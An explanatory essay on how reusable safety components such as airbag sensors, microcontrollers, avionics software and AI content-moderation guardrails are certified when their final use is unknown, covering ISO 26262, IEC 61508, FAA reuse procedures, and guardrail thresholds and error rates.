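# Certifying reusable AI safety components whose deployment context is unknown

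## Safety components, guardrails and the problem of unknown use

A reusable safety component is hardware, software or a trained model that one company, the supplier, develops once and sells to many others. Each buyer, called an integrator, builds the component into its own product and is responsible for that product. Gas sensors, emergency-stop relays and the content filters inside many AI chatbots are all sold this way. The supplier knows how the component works and how it tends to fail, while the integrator, who cannot see inside it, knows the product and the people who use it. The supplier has usually never seen the products the component will end up in.

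The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) describes this split for industrial equipment. The association is an industry body concerned with IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems. Anyone choosing a part for a safety job needs the part's failure data, knowledge of the wider system, the process and its surroundings, and a realistic idea of what inspection and maintenance the site can manage. The manufacturer normally supplies the failure data and has no direct knowledge of the rest. It can report how often a part fails, but nobody can class a failure as safe or dangerous until they know the application. For example, a valve that sticks shut is harmless on a fuel line but may be disastrous on a cooling line.

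### Functional safety, with an airbag as the example

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, an airbag protects people only if its electronics inflate it in a serious crash and at no other time, whereas dashboard padding protects them just by being there.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the guideline volume of the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses the airbag as a worked example. Engineers start from a hazard, here the airbag going off when it shouldn't. They then derive a safety goal, that the airbag must not deploy unless a crash calls for it. Next they decide what the system must do to meet that goal, for instance detect a collision in two separate ways. Finally they choose the hardware, such as two independent accelerometers pointing along different axes and two independent firing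 circuits, with the charge igniting only if both circuits close.

A safety function is a specific action a system must take to prevent or limit a named harm. For an airbag, one safety function is to hold fire until two circuits close, and another is to inflate in a real crash. These functions conflict because requiring a second circuit to close makes a stray firing less likely but a failure to fire a little more likely.

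Safety functions need different degrees of care, so engineers give each one an integrity level, a grade for how much confidence or risk reduction it must provide. Under ISO 26262, they rate how severe the harm would be, how often people are exposed to the situation and how well those people could control the outcome. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. For industrial systems, IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4, defined in terms of failure probabilities. However, engineers can calculate a probability only for random hardware failures. For design mistakes, which include all software faults, they have to judge how carefully the work was done.

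The accelerometer is a component, not a system, because ISO requires a system to have at least a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The distinction matters when reading a sales brochure because a SIL applies to the whole safety function, not to any one part of it. The 61508 Association explains that "SIL 3" on a sensor's certificate means the sensor could be used in functions up to SIL 3 if everything else in the chain is good enough. In some configurations, the same product may achieve no SIL at all.

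Engineers combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A supplier that isn't designing for a particular car can therefore write only part of the safety case. Similarly, under ISO's guideline, assessors can carry out a limited assessment at the supplier's premises, but the full judgement has to wait until the vehicle function is finished. The carmaker normally appoints the people who make that judgement.

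### Compliance, certificates and accreditation

A component complies with a standard if its design, development and documents meet the standard's requirements. A certificate is a certifier's statement that the component complies. Accreditation is an outside body's finding that the certifier is competent and impartial.

People often confuse certification with compliance. The 61508 Association points out that IEC 61508 does not require a certificate. No law or standard protects the word "certificate", so anyone can issue one on any topic, with any amount of testing or none. The standard does require a safety manual, which describes what a component does, under which conditions, and what the integrator still has to do. A component without a safety manual does not comply even if it has a certificate, while one with a proper manual and sound evidence can comply without a certificate.

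The most common problem is the scope of the assessment. Suppose the manufacturer of a tank-level sensor that runs on software asks the certifier to leave the software part of the standard out of the assessment. The association thinks the certifier should then refuse a certificate and issue only a report, since nobody has established that the sensor as a whole complies. Certificates with gaps like this are in circulation, and their figures may apply only to a single best-case setup.

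National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, audit the certifiers. Accreditation is voluntary for functional safety. It adds checks, but does not establish whether a given sensor suits a given tank. The audits are also occasional and examine only a sample of a certifier's work. The association has seen good certificates from unaccredited certifiers and accepts that accredited certifiers may issue bad ones.

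### How a guardrail works

AI products have their own bought-in safety components, such as guardrails. A guardrail checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks, changes or flags some of them. A guardrail that is a trained model for sorting content into allowed and disallowed categories is called a moderation model. It runs alongside a separate model that chats or carries out tasks.

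*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, distinguishes input guards, which check the user's message before the main model receives it, from output guards, which check the answer before the user receives it. Output guards help when an innocent request produces a harmful result, as can happen with image generators. Some products use both kinds and some only one. AI agents, which act through other software, offer more places to check. Microsoft lets customers scan the user's message, the action the agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final answer. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to robots, with guardrails on plans and motor commands.

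A guardrail's content policy is the written list of categories it is meant to detect. Microsoft uses four main harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each item as safe, low, medium or high in severity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each. A higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. The service also returns a yes-or-no flag. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8.

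Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains how one small model computes its score. The integrator supplies the content and a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it promotes physical violence. The model produces a raw value a for the word "yes" and another, b, for "no". The score is e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is always between 0 and 1. If a is 2 and b is 0, the score is about 0.88.

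To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the product acts. An archive of war films might set the violence threshold at 0.95 and let the still through, while an app for small children might set it at 0.3 and block it. Some suppliers offer named settings instead of numbers. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the setting "High" flags only content that very probably breaks the policy, while "Low and above" flags anything with even a slight sign of a violation and so produces many false positives. The names are easy to misread. Microsoft's "Low" setting flags content of low severity and everything worse, so it blocks the most, yet the documentation labels it the least restrictive.

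The application also has to act on the guardrail's result, because even a perfectly accurate result protects nobody if it is ignored. In Google Cloud's service, the guardrail returns a verdict, and the software that called it must stop the message. OpenAI likewise tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. In airbag terms, these suppliers provide the crash sensor and some of the controller, and the integrator builds the firing circuit.

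Guardrails differ in how they receive the policy they enforce. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI explains that developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples labelled under a fixed policy. The classifier receives only the examples, not the policy, so changing the policy means retraining. Newer models take the policy as text along with the content. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks which dietary supplements might lower cholesterol. The model classifies the question as unsafe under its default policy but as safe under a custom policy that permits general health advice.

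The same words can need opposite treatment in different products. Mistral gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. As with the sticking valve, how bad an error is depends on the use. Guardrail errors look harder to measure, though, because the use also determines what counts as an error.

### Misses and false alarms

A guardrail's miss rate is the share of disallowed items it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of allowed items it flags. Benchmarks often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false alarm rate. For the airbag, a miss is when it fails to inflate in a crash, and a false alarm is when it inflates without one. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

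In an invented product with 1,000 messages, 50 are disallowed. The guardrail flags 45 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 harmless ones, so its miss rate is 10%, its false alarm rate is 2%, and about 30% of its flags are mistakes. If a second integrator uses the same guardrail, with the same two rates, in a product where only 5 messages in 1,000 are disallowed, it will flag four or five of them and about 20 harmless ones. Roughly four in five flags will then be mistakes, and the second integrator's users will probably think the guardrail is broken even though it hasn't changed.

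Error rates also vary with the test data. NVIDIA ran its model on three sets of ordinary image-and-text questions, assumed that every item was harmless, and counted the flags. The false alarm rate was 3% on one set, 6% on another and 0.1% on the third. The highest rate was sixty times the lowest, and none of these tests involved a real product.

Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a social platform or a creative tool can accept a few misses in order to block less harmless content, while a clinical tool or a child-safety system should accept more false alarms, because one miss may be unacceptable. The supplier can measure both error rates on test data, but only the integrator knows how serious each error would be in its product.

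### The products and how they reach integrators

Some guardrails come bundled with a cloud service. Microsoft applies a default guardrail to nearly all the models it sells directly through its Azure cloud service, and customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off the harm filters. Customers can still weaken the protection by accident, because a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the underlying model's. If the agent's guardrail covers only the user's message and the final answer, the agent's tool calls go unscanned. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Bedrock Guardrails, and its *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests uses as different as a chatbot, a bank blocking requests for illegal investment advice, and a call centre removing personal details from transcripts.

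Integrators can also call a guardrail as a separate service over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's free moderation endpoint and AWS's guardrails can both be used this way, and Google Cloud's Model Armor can screen traffic for models running on other companies' clouds. The supplier of any hosted service can change the underlying model, and AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* states that the company's updates apply automatically.

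The remaining route is to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the maker has published, and run it on one's own machines. The current choices include:

- Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, which Meta built to work with its Llama 4 models, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. NVIDIA (2025) gives its release date as April 29, 2025.
- gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes.
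- Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, a model of 4 billion parameters that NVIDIA released in June 2026.
- Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, which Mistral released in August 2026 and which runs on a single modest graphics card.
- Granite Guardian, from IBM, which can also check the function calls that agents make.

Artificial Analysis also tested Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The supplier of a downloadable model may learn how many people downloaded it, but cannot tell from the download count what they built with it.

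Sometimes the supplier of a safety component is two steps away from its user. UiPath's release notes, *May 2026* (2026), announce a harmful-content guardrail "Powered by Azure AI Content Safety". Microsoft supplies the filter, UiPath builds it into a platform, and UiPath's customers use that platform to build software agents for purposes that Microsoft may never hear about.

There are four ways to handle certification of a safety component, such as a gas sensor or a moderation model, when nobody knows which product it will go into. The first is to certify the component against an assumed use, which the supplier writes down and the integrator must match. In ISO 26262, such a component is called a safety element out of context. The second is to accept a component only inside a real system, as regulators do in aviation and rail. The third, favored by some safety engineers, is to certify only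 whole systems, because they consider a component on its own neither safe nor unsafe. The fourth is to make the product maker responsible, by law or by contract, whatever certificate the component came with.

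## Certifying a part against an assumed use in cars and industry

An assessor can check a conditional claim without knowing whether the condition will ever hold. Suppose a supplier claims that its software will stop a mechanical arm within a few centimetres of the target, provided the arm's angle sensor is accurate to a stated figure. The assessor can check this claim by examining the software, and the integrator can measure the sensor's accuracy once there is a machine. The case for certifying a part before anyone knows its use depends on separating these two checks. The supplier writes down the condition and shows that the result follows from it, and the integrator later confirms that the condition holds in the real product, so nobody has to call the part safe on its own.

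The 61508 Association thinks it makes sense to assess a part separately, in addition to the finished system, because the assessor has to see detailed processes and confidential design information. Few suppliers would show these to every customer. Texas Instruments' *Safety Element Out of Context* (2023) describes developing a chip this way as an efficient use of resources. If fifty carmakers each had to examine the same processor from scratch, most would probably do it worse than one well-equipped assessor.

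### The steps in ISO 26262

When a car supplier has a customer, the two companies sign what ISO calls a Development Interface Agreement, which sets out who does each piece of safety work and who reviews it. The customer usually provides the safety requirements. The supplier of a safety element out of context (SEooC) has no customer to provide them, so it has to assume them. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, lists microcontrollers and communication software as typical SEooCs.

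In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues took a real software component through the whole process. The software runs on a wheel loader, a construction machine with a bucket on a lifting arm, and moves the arm to a preset position when the driver presses a button. ISO 26262 covered only passenger vehicles of up to 3,500 kg at the time, but makers of heavy vehicles were already preparing for an edition with a wider scope.

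The team began by assuming the vehicle function and the equipment around the software: a control lever, the button, an angle sensor on the arm, a stored target position, a reading of the ground speed, and a hydraulic controller to carry out the commands. They assumed nothing about the rest of the arm's controls, which were irrelevant to this component.

Next they assumed the hazards. The arm might move when nobody wants it to, which is dangerous in road traffic and around bystanders. The hydraulic system might also leak, and a high-pressure leak can produce an oil mist that catches fire on a hot surface. The software doesn't cause leaks, but it can make one worse by pumping on while the arm fails to rise. The team considered both hazards at high speed, during short loading runs and while driving with a full bucket. They then derived six safety requirements, each with an assumed ASIL:

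- Go to the safe state at high speed (ASIL B).
- Stop the arm within 0.04 radians, a little over 2 degrees, of the target (ASIL B).
- Go to the safe state if an input is wrong (ASIL B).
- Go to the safe state if the movement takes longer than the arm's maximum raising time (ASIL A).
- Never start unintentionally (ASIL B).
- Go to the safe state while the driver is moving the arm by hand (ASIL B).

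In the safe state, the software is inactive and commands zero hydraulic flow.

The supplier then develops the part and verifies it against these requirements as though a customer had written them. Since no requirement was stricter than ASIL B, Šljivo and colleagues used the inspections and tests that ISO 26262 recommends for that level, along with an analysis of how the effects of a wrong or missing input would spread through the software. The choice of ASIL is partly a commercial guess, because too low a level excludes customers who need a higher one, while too high a level makes the supplier pay for evidence that few customers need.

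When the part is finished, the supplier publishes a safety manual containing the assumed safety requirements and the assumptions of use, the conditions that the integrator must make true. According to ZVEI, the integrator then has to do several things:

- Compare the assumed requirements with the real ones, which it has derived from its own vehicle's hazards.
- Make sure that every applicable assumption of use holds.
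- Find another way to meet any real requirement that the part doesn't cover.
- Follow the manual's instructions, and justify any departure from them.

If the assumed and real conditions don't match, the integrator can add a safety measure elsewhere in the vehicle, reject the part, or have it changed. Šljivo and colleagues say that any change to the part means reassessing all the claims attached to it. ZVEI warns that companies deciding whether to buy a ready-made part easily overlook the effort of integrating it.

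A part built for many customers usually contains functions that a given customer doesn't need. ISO 26262 accepts this if the integrator can make sure that the unneeded functions stay switched off. ZVEI suggests monitoring the program's flow while it runs, or measuring during tests which of the part's functions the application calls. Aviation projects may have to remove unused code. ZVEI objects that removal produces a special version for one customer, which no longer benefits from other customers' use of the standard version.

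### One component in two machines

Šljivo and colleagues put their software into two loaders from the same product line. The larger one works only on closed construction sites, and its arm takes about 10 seconds to rise under full load. The smaller one often works elsewhere, such as in public services, and its arm rises twice as fast.

The requirement to stop within 0.04 radians mattered for safety only on the small loader. The large loader does rough work in a controlled area, where a badly placed arm is a nuisance rather than a hazard, so the team downgraded the requirement there to an ordinary quality matter. Keeping it as a safety requirement would have been a problem, because nothing in the large loader ensured that the sensor readings and the stored position were correct. The team gave the small loader a better angle sensor and added an error-detecting code to catch accidental changes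 to the stored position.

This is decent evidence that the process can work. The assumption about the sensor was written down, so the integrators knew what to check, and they reached a different answer for each machine without changing the component. But the test was easy, because the same researchers wrote and checked the assumptions, and the two machines are closely related. A crane manufacturer that had never met the supplier would probably have found the manual harder to apply.

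### Assumptions of use in chip manuals

STMicroelectronics' *STM8AF Series safety manual* (2020) lists eight assumptions of use for a commercial family of small microcontrollers for cars, and makes the integrator responsible for checking the final application against them. For example, the vehicle's safety goals may be no higher than ASIL B, and the product may last no longer than 10 years. The safety functions also may not depend on the chip entering or leaving a low-power state, and the application software may not mix safety functions with anything else.

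Two of the assumptions concern what happens after a fault. If the application software can still respond, the chip reports the fault and the software takes the whole system to a safe state. If it can't, an external watchdog, a separate timer that monitors regular signals from the processor, resets the chip and shuts the system down. The integrator has to confirm that this is compatible with its own definition of a safe state. Shutting down is acceptable for a heated seat but may be disastrous for power steering on a bend. A steering manufacturer can discover this problem before buying the chip by reading the manual carefully.

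ST also states who must provide each protective mechanism. Of the first five for the processor core, ST builds in one, an automatic reset when the processor reads an invalid instruction. The integrator must supply the other four, including a regular self-test of the processor, which ST describes as the main asset in the chip's safety concept. A buyer who sees "up to ASIL B" and skips the rest of the manual therefore gets much less protection than the phrase suggests.

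The manual follows the SEooC approach, but ST didn't design the chip to fulfil specific safety requirements. It evaluated an off-the-shelf product under a separate clause of ISO 26262, and the full evaluation report is available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Similarly, Microchip's *Integration into a Safety-related System* describes "safety ready" devices developed under a quality-managed process, which in the car industry usually means sound ordinary engineering and not development to an ASIL. Integrators therefore can't rely on these labels to learn how a part was developed.

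Microchip, another chipmaker, gives some concrete assumptions. Under its *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements*, the integrator must properly terminate all clock signals and connect the device to a processor that reads its status. Under its *System-level Software Safety Requirements*, the integrator's code must monitor the status registers, act on any fault and return to a safe state. An engineer can check each requirement with a circuit diagram or a code review.

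An integrator that can't meet one of the assumptions may still be able to use the part. Microchip lets it show that an alternative works about as well, or that the assumption is irrelevant, for instance because the product doesn't use the module concerned. Otherwise, the integrator must estimate how much the deviation raises the failure rate and worsens the fault-detection figures. If it does none of these things, the supplier's failure analysis is no longer valid for that product. This rule seems sensible because it makes the integrator justify or assess each mismatch and leaves the decision with the company that knows the product.

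The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and the next one is still in draft. Part 8 covers existing software, existing hardware and proven-in-use arguments. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on its draft on October 14, 2026, so voting should end in early January 2027. Part 10, the guideline that explains SEooCs, was still a working draft in March 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Road vehicles*. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the testing company UL, predicted a release in 2027, which now looks optimistic, at least for Part 10.

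### Safety manuals and certificates under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 divides the work in much the same way. It requires a safety manual with evidence for every claim. A certificate is optional and can't replace the manual. The 61508 Association recommends keeping certificates to a page or two, which is enough for a conclusion but not for the failure modes, permitted configurations and maintenance instructions that an integrator must account for in the design. The manual may consist of several documents under other names, as long as anyone who might use the part can get the information.

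Annexes to the standard, both called Annex D, set out the contents for hardware and for software. The association turns them into a checklist of 22 items, which fall roughly into these groups:

- **Identity and purpose:** the exact version, the safety functions it performs, their timing limits and the applications the supplier had in mind.
- **Failures:** each way the part can fail, how often, and how much of this its own diagnostics detect.
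- **Grade:** the systematic capability, and how much redundancy the part has or needs.
- **Conditions:** environmental limits, features that nobody may use for safety, and any diagnostics that other equipment must provide.
- **Upkeep:** installation, maintenance, periodic tests, service life, and where to report failures.

Software doesn't wear out, so its manual largely omits failure rates. The supplier instead describes the software's specification, interfaces, operating environment, resource needs, installation and compatibility. The manual must also describe the safe state the software reverts to after certain failures. The association considers it essential to list the design assumptions, since no supplier can design for every possibility. It also wants the manual to cover security, including the measures left to the integrator.

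Suppliers can't complete some items. STMicroelectronics' *STM32MP1 series safety manual* goes through the hardware annex entry by entry. One entry covers what the chip outputs when its diagnostics find a fault. ST answers that the application software decides this, so the manual can't describe it. That is probably the right answer, but the integrator then has to work out an important part of the chip's behavior.

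The association also warns of problems with certificates other than missing parts of the standard. A certificate may cover a software version that the manufacturer no longer sells. If the certificate is several years old and nobody has audited the manufacturer since, there is no assurance that the manufacturer still works the same way. The association also calls failure rates quoted to two or three decimal places inappropriate or even misleading, because engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of ten or so. These warnings are based on experience in the trade, not a survey, so it is hard to say how common the problems are.

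It also points out that engineers certifying a complicated device usually predict its failure rate from a database of standard components, such as resistors and capacitors, which nobody expects to have certificates, so every chain of certificates starts with something uncertified. This helps the case for assessing parts, because it shows that what matters is relevant data about the part, not a certificate. The association even thinks it is sometimes easier and safer for engineers to design their own device from ordinary components, using the standard's principles, and then correct the predicted failure rates with data from the plant.

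### Why the part has a capability and the function has a SIL

IEC 61508 grades a part's systematic capability from SC 1 to SC 4. The grade is a claim about design mistakes, including software faults, and it sets the highest SIL the part can be used for. If the integrator follows the safety manual, the design of an SC 3 part is adequate for functions up to SIL 3. The grade is based on the measures the supplier took to avoid and control faults, not on a measured failure rate.

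The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, a guide for assessors, illustrates those measures with an informal scale of rigor from the standard. At the lowest level, the minimum for SIL 1 and 2, engineers may rely on judgement, as when they test a program from the outside and decide that it has passed. At the middle level, the minimum for SIL 3 where suitable methods exist, they need objective criteria, such as a measurement of how much of the code the tests exercised. At the top level, they need systematic reasoning, such as a formal proof. SIL 4 requires the highest level available. The assessors must also be more independent as the SIL rises, from at least an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

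A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function rather than a single part, because the other parts can fail too. For example, a tank's shutdown function might consist of a level sensor, a controller and a valve, each of which fails to respond to 1 demand in 500. The function fails if any one of them does, so it fails on about 3 demands in 500. If the plant can tolerate only 2 in 500, the function falls short even though each part is within the limit. The integrator decides whether to add a second valve, test the parts more often or buy a better sensor. Similarly, ZVEI notes that when programs of different grades share a computer without protection between them, the whole can't have a higher integrity than its weakest element.

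### Software that already exists

Engineers rarely write everything from scratch, and a lot of useful software predates the safety function that somebody now wants it for. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers three routes for it:

- **Route 1S, compliant development:** the supplier developed the software to IEC 61508 in the first place.
- **Route 2S, proven in use:** the software's record in an earlier, closely matching use stands in for evidence about its development.
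- **Route 3S, assessment of non-compliant development:** the supplier worked in some other way, and somebody assembles the missing specifications, analyses and test results afterwards.

ISO 26262 has a similar set for cars, consisting of SEooCs, qualified existing parts and parts proven in use.

Proven in use is an appealing route because a program that has run for years on thousands of machines seems to have passed a bigger test than any laboratory could arrange. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 handled it awkwardly, since its requirements referred to a clause in the hardware part of the standard, which excludes software. The technical specification IEC TS 61508-3-1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), supplied proper conditions for software and limited the claim to SIL 1 or SIL 2 functions.

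The claimant must have a description of the software that meets the standard's rules for a requirements specification and covers the previous use. The claimant must also document every combination of input data, execution order and timing that will occur in the new use and for which it claims a record. It needs adequate evidence that this documentation is complete. Combinations outside the claim must meet separate requirements.

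The combinations must also have occurred in the old use with the same relative frequency as they will in the new one, and the claimant has to justify that forecast. It isn't enough for each input to have occurred before, as an invented example shows. A temperature-control program has processed 100,000 readings in dairies, 2% of them above 80 °C, without a failure. It contains a fault that shows up once in every 10,000 of these hot readings. The dairies had only 2,000 hot readings, so the expected number of failures was 0.2, and there was about an 82% chance of seeing none. Their clean record was therefore weak evidence that the program handles hot readings correctly. A brewery then installs the program, and 30% of its readings are above 80 °C. It can expect three failures over the next 100,000 readings.

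Even if software is deterministic, a combination that worked once may fail later. According to IEC, hidden internal states can change what the program does even when the documented combination is the same. One success is therefore not enough, and the claimant needs a record with a realistic mix of combinations.

The old and new uses must also have identical hardware, down to the processor, memory, clock and bus behavior, and an identical pattern of demands on the software. Even with such a record, the claimant must analyse the operating experience, analyse whether the software and its hardware suit the new application, and test the two together. For each test goal, it must estimate how much confidence the tests provide and show that this is enough. IEC suggests dividing the inputs mathematically into classes to make the job manageable, and admits that the demonstration may be difficult when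 the inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. The demonstration would surely be harder still for free text typed by the public.

The 61508 Association is wary of proven-in-use certificates for related reasons. It says the approach suits companies with close access to the part in its final application, because the evidence concerns one specific configuration. Accredited and unaccredited certifiers still issue certificates that rely on it. The association strongly recommends that buyers challenge the manufacturer and the certifier, and read the safety manual in detail.

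Voting on the software part of the next edition of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on November 13, 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. The new text incorporates the 2016 conditions for reused software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4, which should remove the old limit to the two lower levels. It also clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that a part achieves. The draft that IEC circulated in February 2025 kept the software safety manual as a mandatory annex. In another part of the standard, IEC has revised the annex on proven in use and added explanations and examples.

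### Assumptions and guarantees as contracts

The standards require the supplier to state its assumptions and the integrator to check them, but Šljivo and colleagues found no guidance in ISO 26262 on how to do so systematically. They propose writing each claim as a contract ⟨A, G⟩, where A is an assumption about the component's surroundings and G is a guarantee about the component's behavior that holds if A is true.

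A component's contracts can be strong or weak. The assumption of a strong contract must hold in every system for which the supplier intends the component, so an integrator who can't satisfy it can't use the component as it stands. A weak contract, written ⟨B, H⟩, guarantees H only in those intended systems where the assumption B holds. Where B is false, the integrator can't rely on H but may still use the component if the system doesn't need H.

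The lifting-arm software has contracts of both kinds. One of the strong ones is about speed:

- **A:** the integrator has set the speed limit somewhere between 0 and 20 km/h.
- **G:** whenever the machine's speed is above that limit, the software is inactive and commands zero flow.

The team set the limit at 20 km/h for the large loader and 10 km/h for the small one. Both settings satisfy A, so G holds in both machines and the supplier's evidence for G applies to both. An integrator who set the limit at 30 km/h would be outside the contract, even if the tests at 20 km/h had gone well.

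A weak contract covers the accuracy of the arm:

- **B:** the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the hydraulics add an error of no more than 0.01, and the stored position adds none.
- **H:** if the software's own command is accurate to 0.01 radians, the arm stops within 0.04 radians of the target.

The total, 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04, meets the component's accuracy requirement. The 0.01 for the software is a target until development ends, when the supplier replaces it with the actual figure. If that figure were 0.02, the total would be 0.05 and the component would miss the requirement. In the small loader, the better sensor and the protected memory make B true, so the team can rely on H. In the large loader B is false, but the team doesn't need H there.

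The team also wrote a stricter weak contract, under which the software never sends a wrong flow command as long as the sensor reading and the stored position are never wrong. Neither machine satisfies it. Meeting it would have cost too much for the small loader, and the accuracy contract was enough to meet the requirement. A supplier can therefore offer several levels of guarantee for the same part, and each integrator can pay for the level it needs.

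Another strong contract requires the integrator to set the timer that guards against leaks to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's raising time. That gives 10 to 12 seconds on the large loader and about 5 to 6 on the small one. If somebody copied a setting of 11 seconds from the large machine to the small one, the software could pump oil into a leak for nearly twice as long as it should. Comparing the setting with the range in the contract would catch the mistake. Copying errors like this are to be expected when parts are reused, and they are probably the best argument for writing assumptions in a form that a tool can check.

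The method has limits, which Šljivo and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It works only if the rest of the vehicle has contracts too, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the assumptions with. It can't catch an assumption the supplier never thought to write down. Some safety information is also impractical to formalise, so real contracts mix formulas with ordinary sentences. Tools can check the formulas, but an engineer still has to read the sentences and decide whether the requirements the supplier assumed match the machine's actual requirements.

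## Accepting a part only inside a real system in aviation and rail

An integrator can check only the assumptions that a supplier wrote down. Aviation Today, a trade magazine, gives the example of a software library that draws the horizon on a pilot's main display. If its developers wrote it for airplanes that never bank beyond 90 degrees, airline pilots would never notice the limit, so the developers might not think to mention it until somebody wanted to use the library in an aircraft that rolls further.

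Aviation and rail regulators deal with this by approving specific aircraft, pieces of equipment or railway installations, rather than a part on its own. A reusable part can still earn credit, which means later projects needn't repeat some of the work.

There is a good case for this stricter rule. Much of the evidence about a part doesn't exist until the part is in place. The supplier of an operating system can't know how much memory will be free on an aircraft's computer, because that depends on the other programs. The same goes for timing, data flow between programs and anything that needs a flight test. A real project also tests the supplier's list of assumptions, because people who didn't write the list have to build with it and may discover what it omits. Buyers are also less likely to think that credit given to a part covers their whole product, as they do when they misread "SIL 3" on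 a sensor's certificate.

However, the first project exposes only the assumptions that the first aircraft violates. The horizon library would have passed easily on an airliner. Most of the protection therefore has to come from rechecking the assumptions in every later project, which certification against an assumed use also requires. The stricter rule mainly adds a regulator who can examine each of those checks, whereas a carmaker normally appoints its own assessors.

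### How a component earns an acceptance letter

The American procedure is in Advisory Circular 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator. The circular is optional, and the FAA still lists it as active. It builds on DO-178B, a standard that sets objectives for aircraft software and now has a later edition, DO-178C. The number of objectives depends on how critical the software is, from Level A, the strictest, down to Level E.

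Before 2004, a supplier whose software had already passed on one aircraft had two options for the next. It could submit all its records again and repeat the work, or it could trace them back through the old approval and justify them for the new one. No procedure let a supplier carry accepted records straight from one company's project to another's. The circular created one:

1. At the start of a real project, the supplier, the integrator and the company applying for approval agree in writing that the component is meant for reuse.
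2. The supplier develops the component and assembles a separate set of records for it.
3. The integrator builds it in, confirms the supplier's assumptions and meets the remaining objectives.
4. The FAA approves the aircraft, engine or equipment.
5. The FAA writes an acceptance letter and sends it to the supplier.

The FAA authorises individual pieces of equipment, such as radios, as well as whole aircraft, and a component can receive its letter through either kind of project. If the equipment is closely tied to the aircraft, the FAA usually waits to issue the letter until it has approved the installation too.

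*Software Reuse in Airborne Systems* (Rierson, 2003), a training course for FAA engineers based on a late draft of the circular, includes a sample letter for an operating system. The letter accepts one version of the operating system at Level C, with one type of microprocessor. It excludes the code that connects the operating system to the circuit board, so a later user would have to get that code approved separately. It also records that the first integrator tested the operating system on the ground and in flight.

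A later project can use the component without another FAA review of its records if the component is unchanged, the use is within the limits in the acceptance letter and nobody has identified a safety concern. The FAA still reads the letter, contacts the office that issued it, and checks the integrator's plans and the component's performance in service. The FAA says the letter should emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. The new applicant must show that its complete system meets every applicable objective, and the FAA can reopen the supplier's records if it finds a problem.

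### Two rows of a credit table

The supplier fills in a table with a row for each DO-178B objective, giving the credit sought (full, partial or none), the assumptions, the evidence and the work left to the integrator. The FAA defines credit as full only if the integrator has to do nothing more to meet the objective. Otherwise the credit is partial at best, even if the supplier has explained exactly what to do.

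The two rows below are for an invented Level A operating system. They follow Rierson's notes on what suppliers can usually claim.

| Objective | Credit | Assumptions | Supplier's evidence | Work left to the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source code complies with its detailed requirements | Full | The integrator doesn't change the source code | Reviews that compare each piece of code with its requirement | None for the operating system's own code |
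| Tests show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself | Partial | The source code, compiler and compiler settings stay the same | Tests and coverage measurements on the source code | Trace the compiled program back to the source code on the aircraft's own processor, and test anything the compiler added |

The supplier can earn full credit in the first row because comparing code with its requirements doesn't involve the aircraft. The integrator still has to review its own programs, but not the operating system again.

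The second row takes more explaining. Suppose the operating system lets a program write to a block of memory only if the program owns the block and the block is unlocked. Three tests cover this decision:

- The program owns the block and it is unlocked, so the system allows the write.
- The program doesn't own the block and it is unlocked, so the system refuses.
- The program owns the block and it is locked, so the system refuses.

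Comparing the first two results shows that ownership matters by itself, and comparing the first and last shows the same for the lock. The supplier can run these tests once for everybody. But the processor runs the compiled program, and a compiler may add instructions that correspond to nothing in the source code. These additions depend on the compiler and the processor, so the integrator has to finish the testing.

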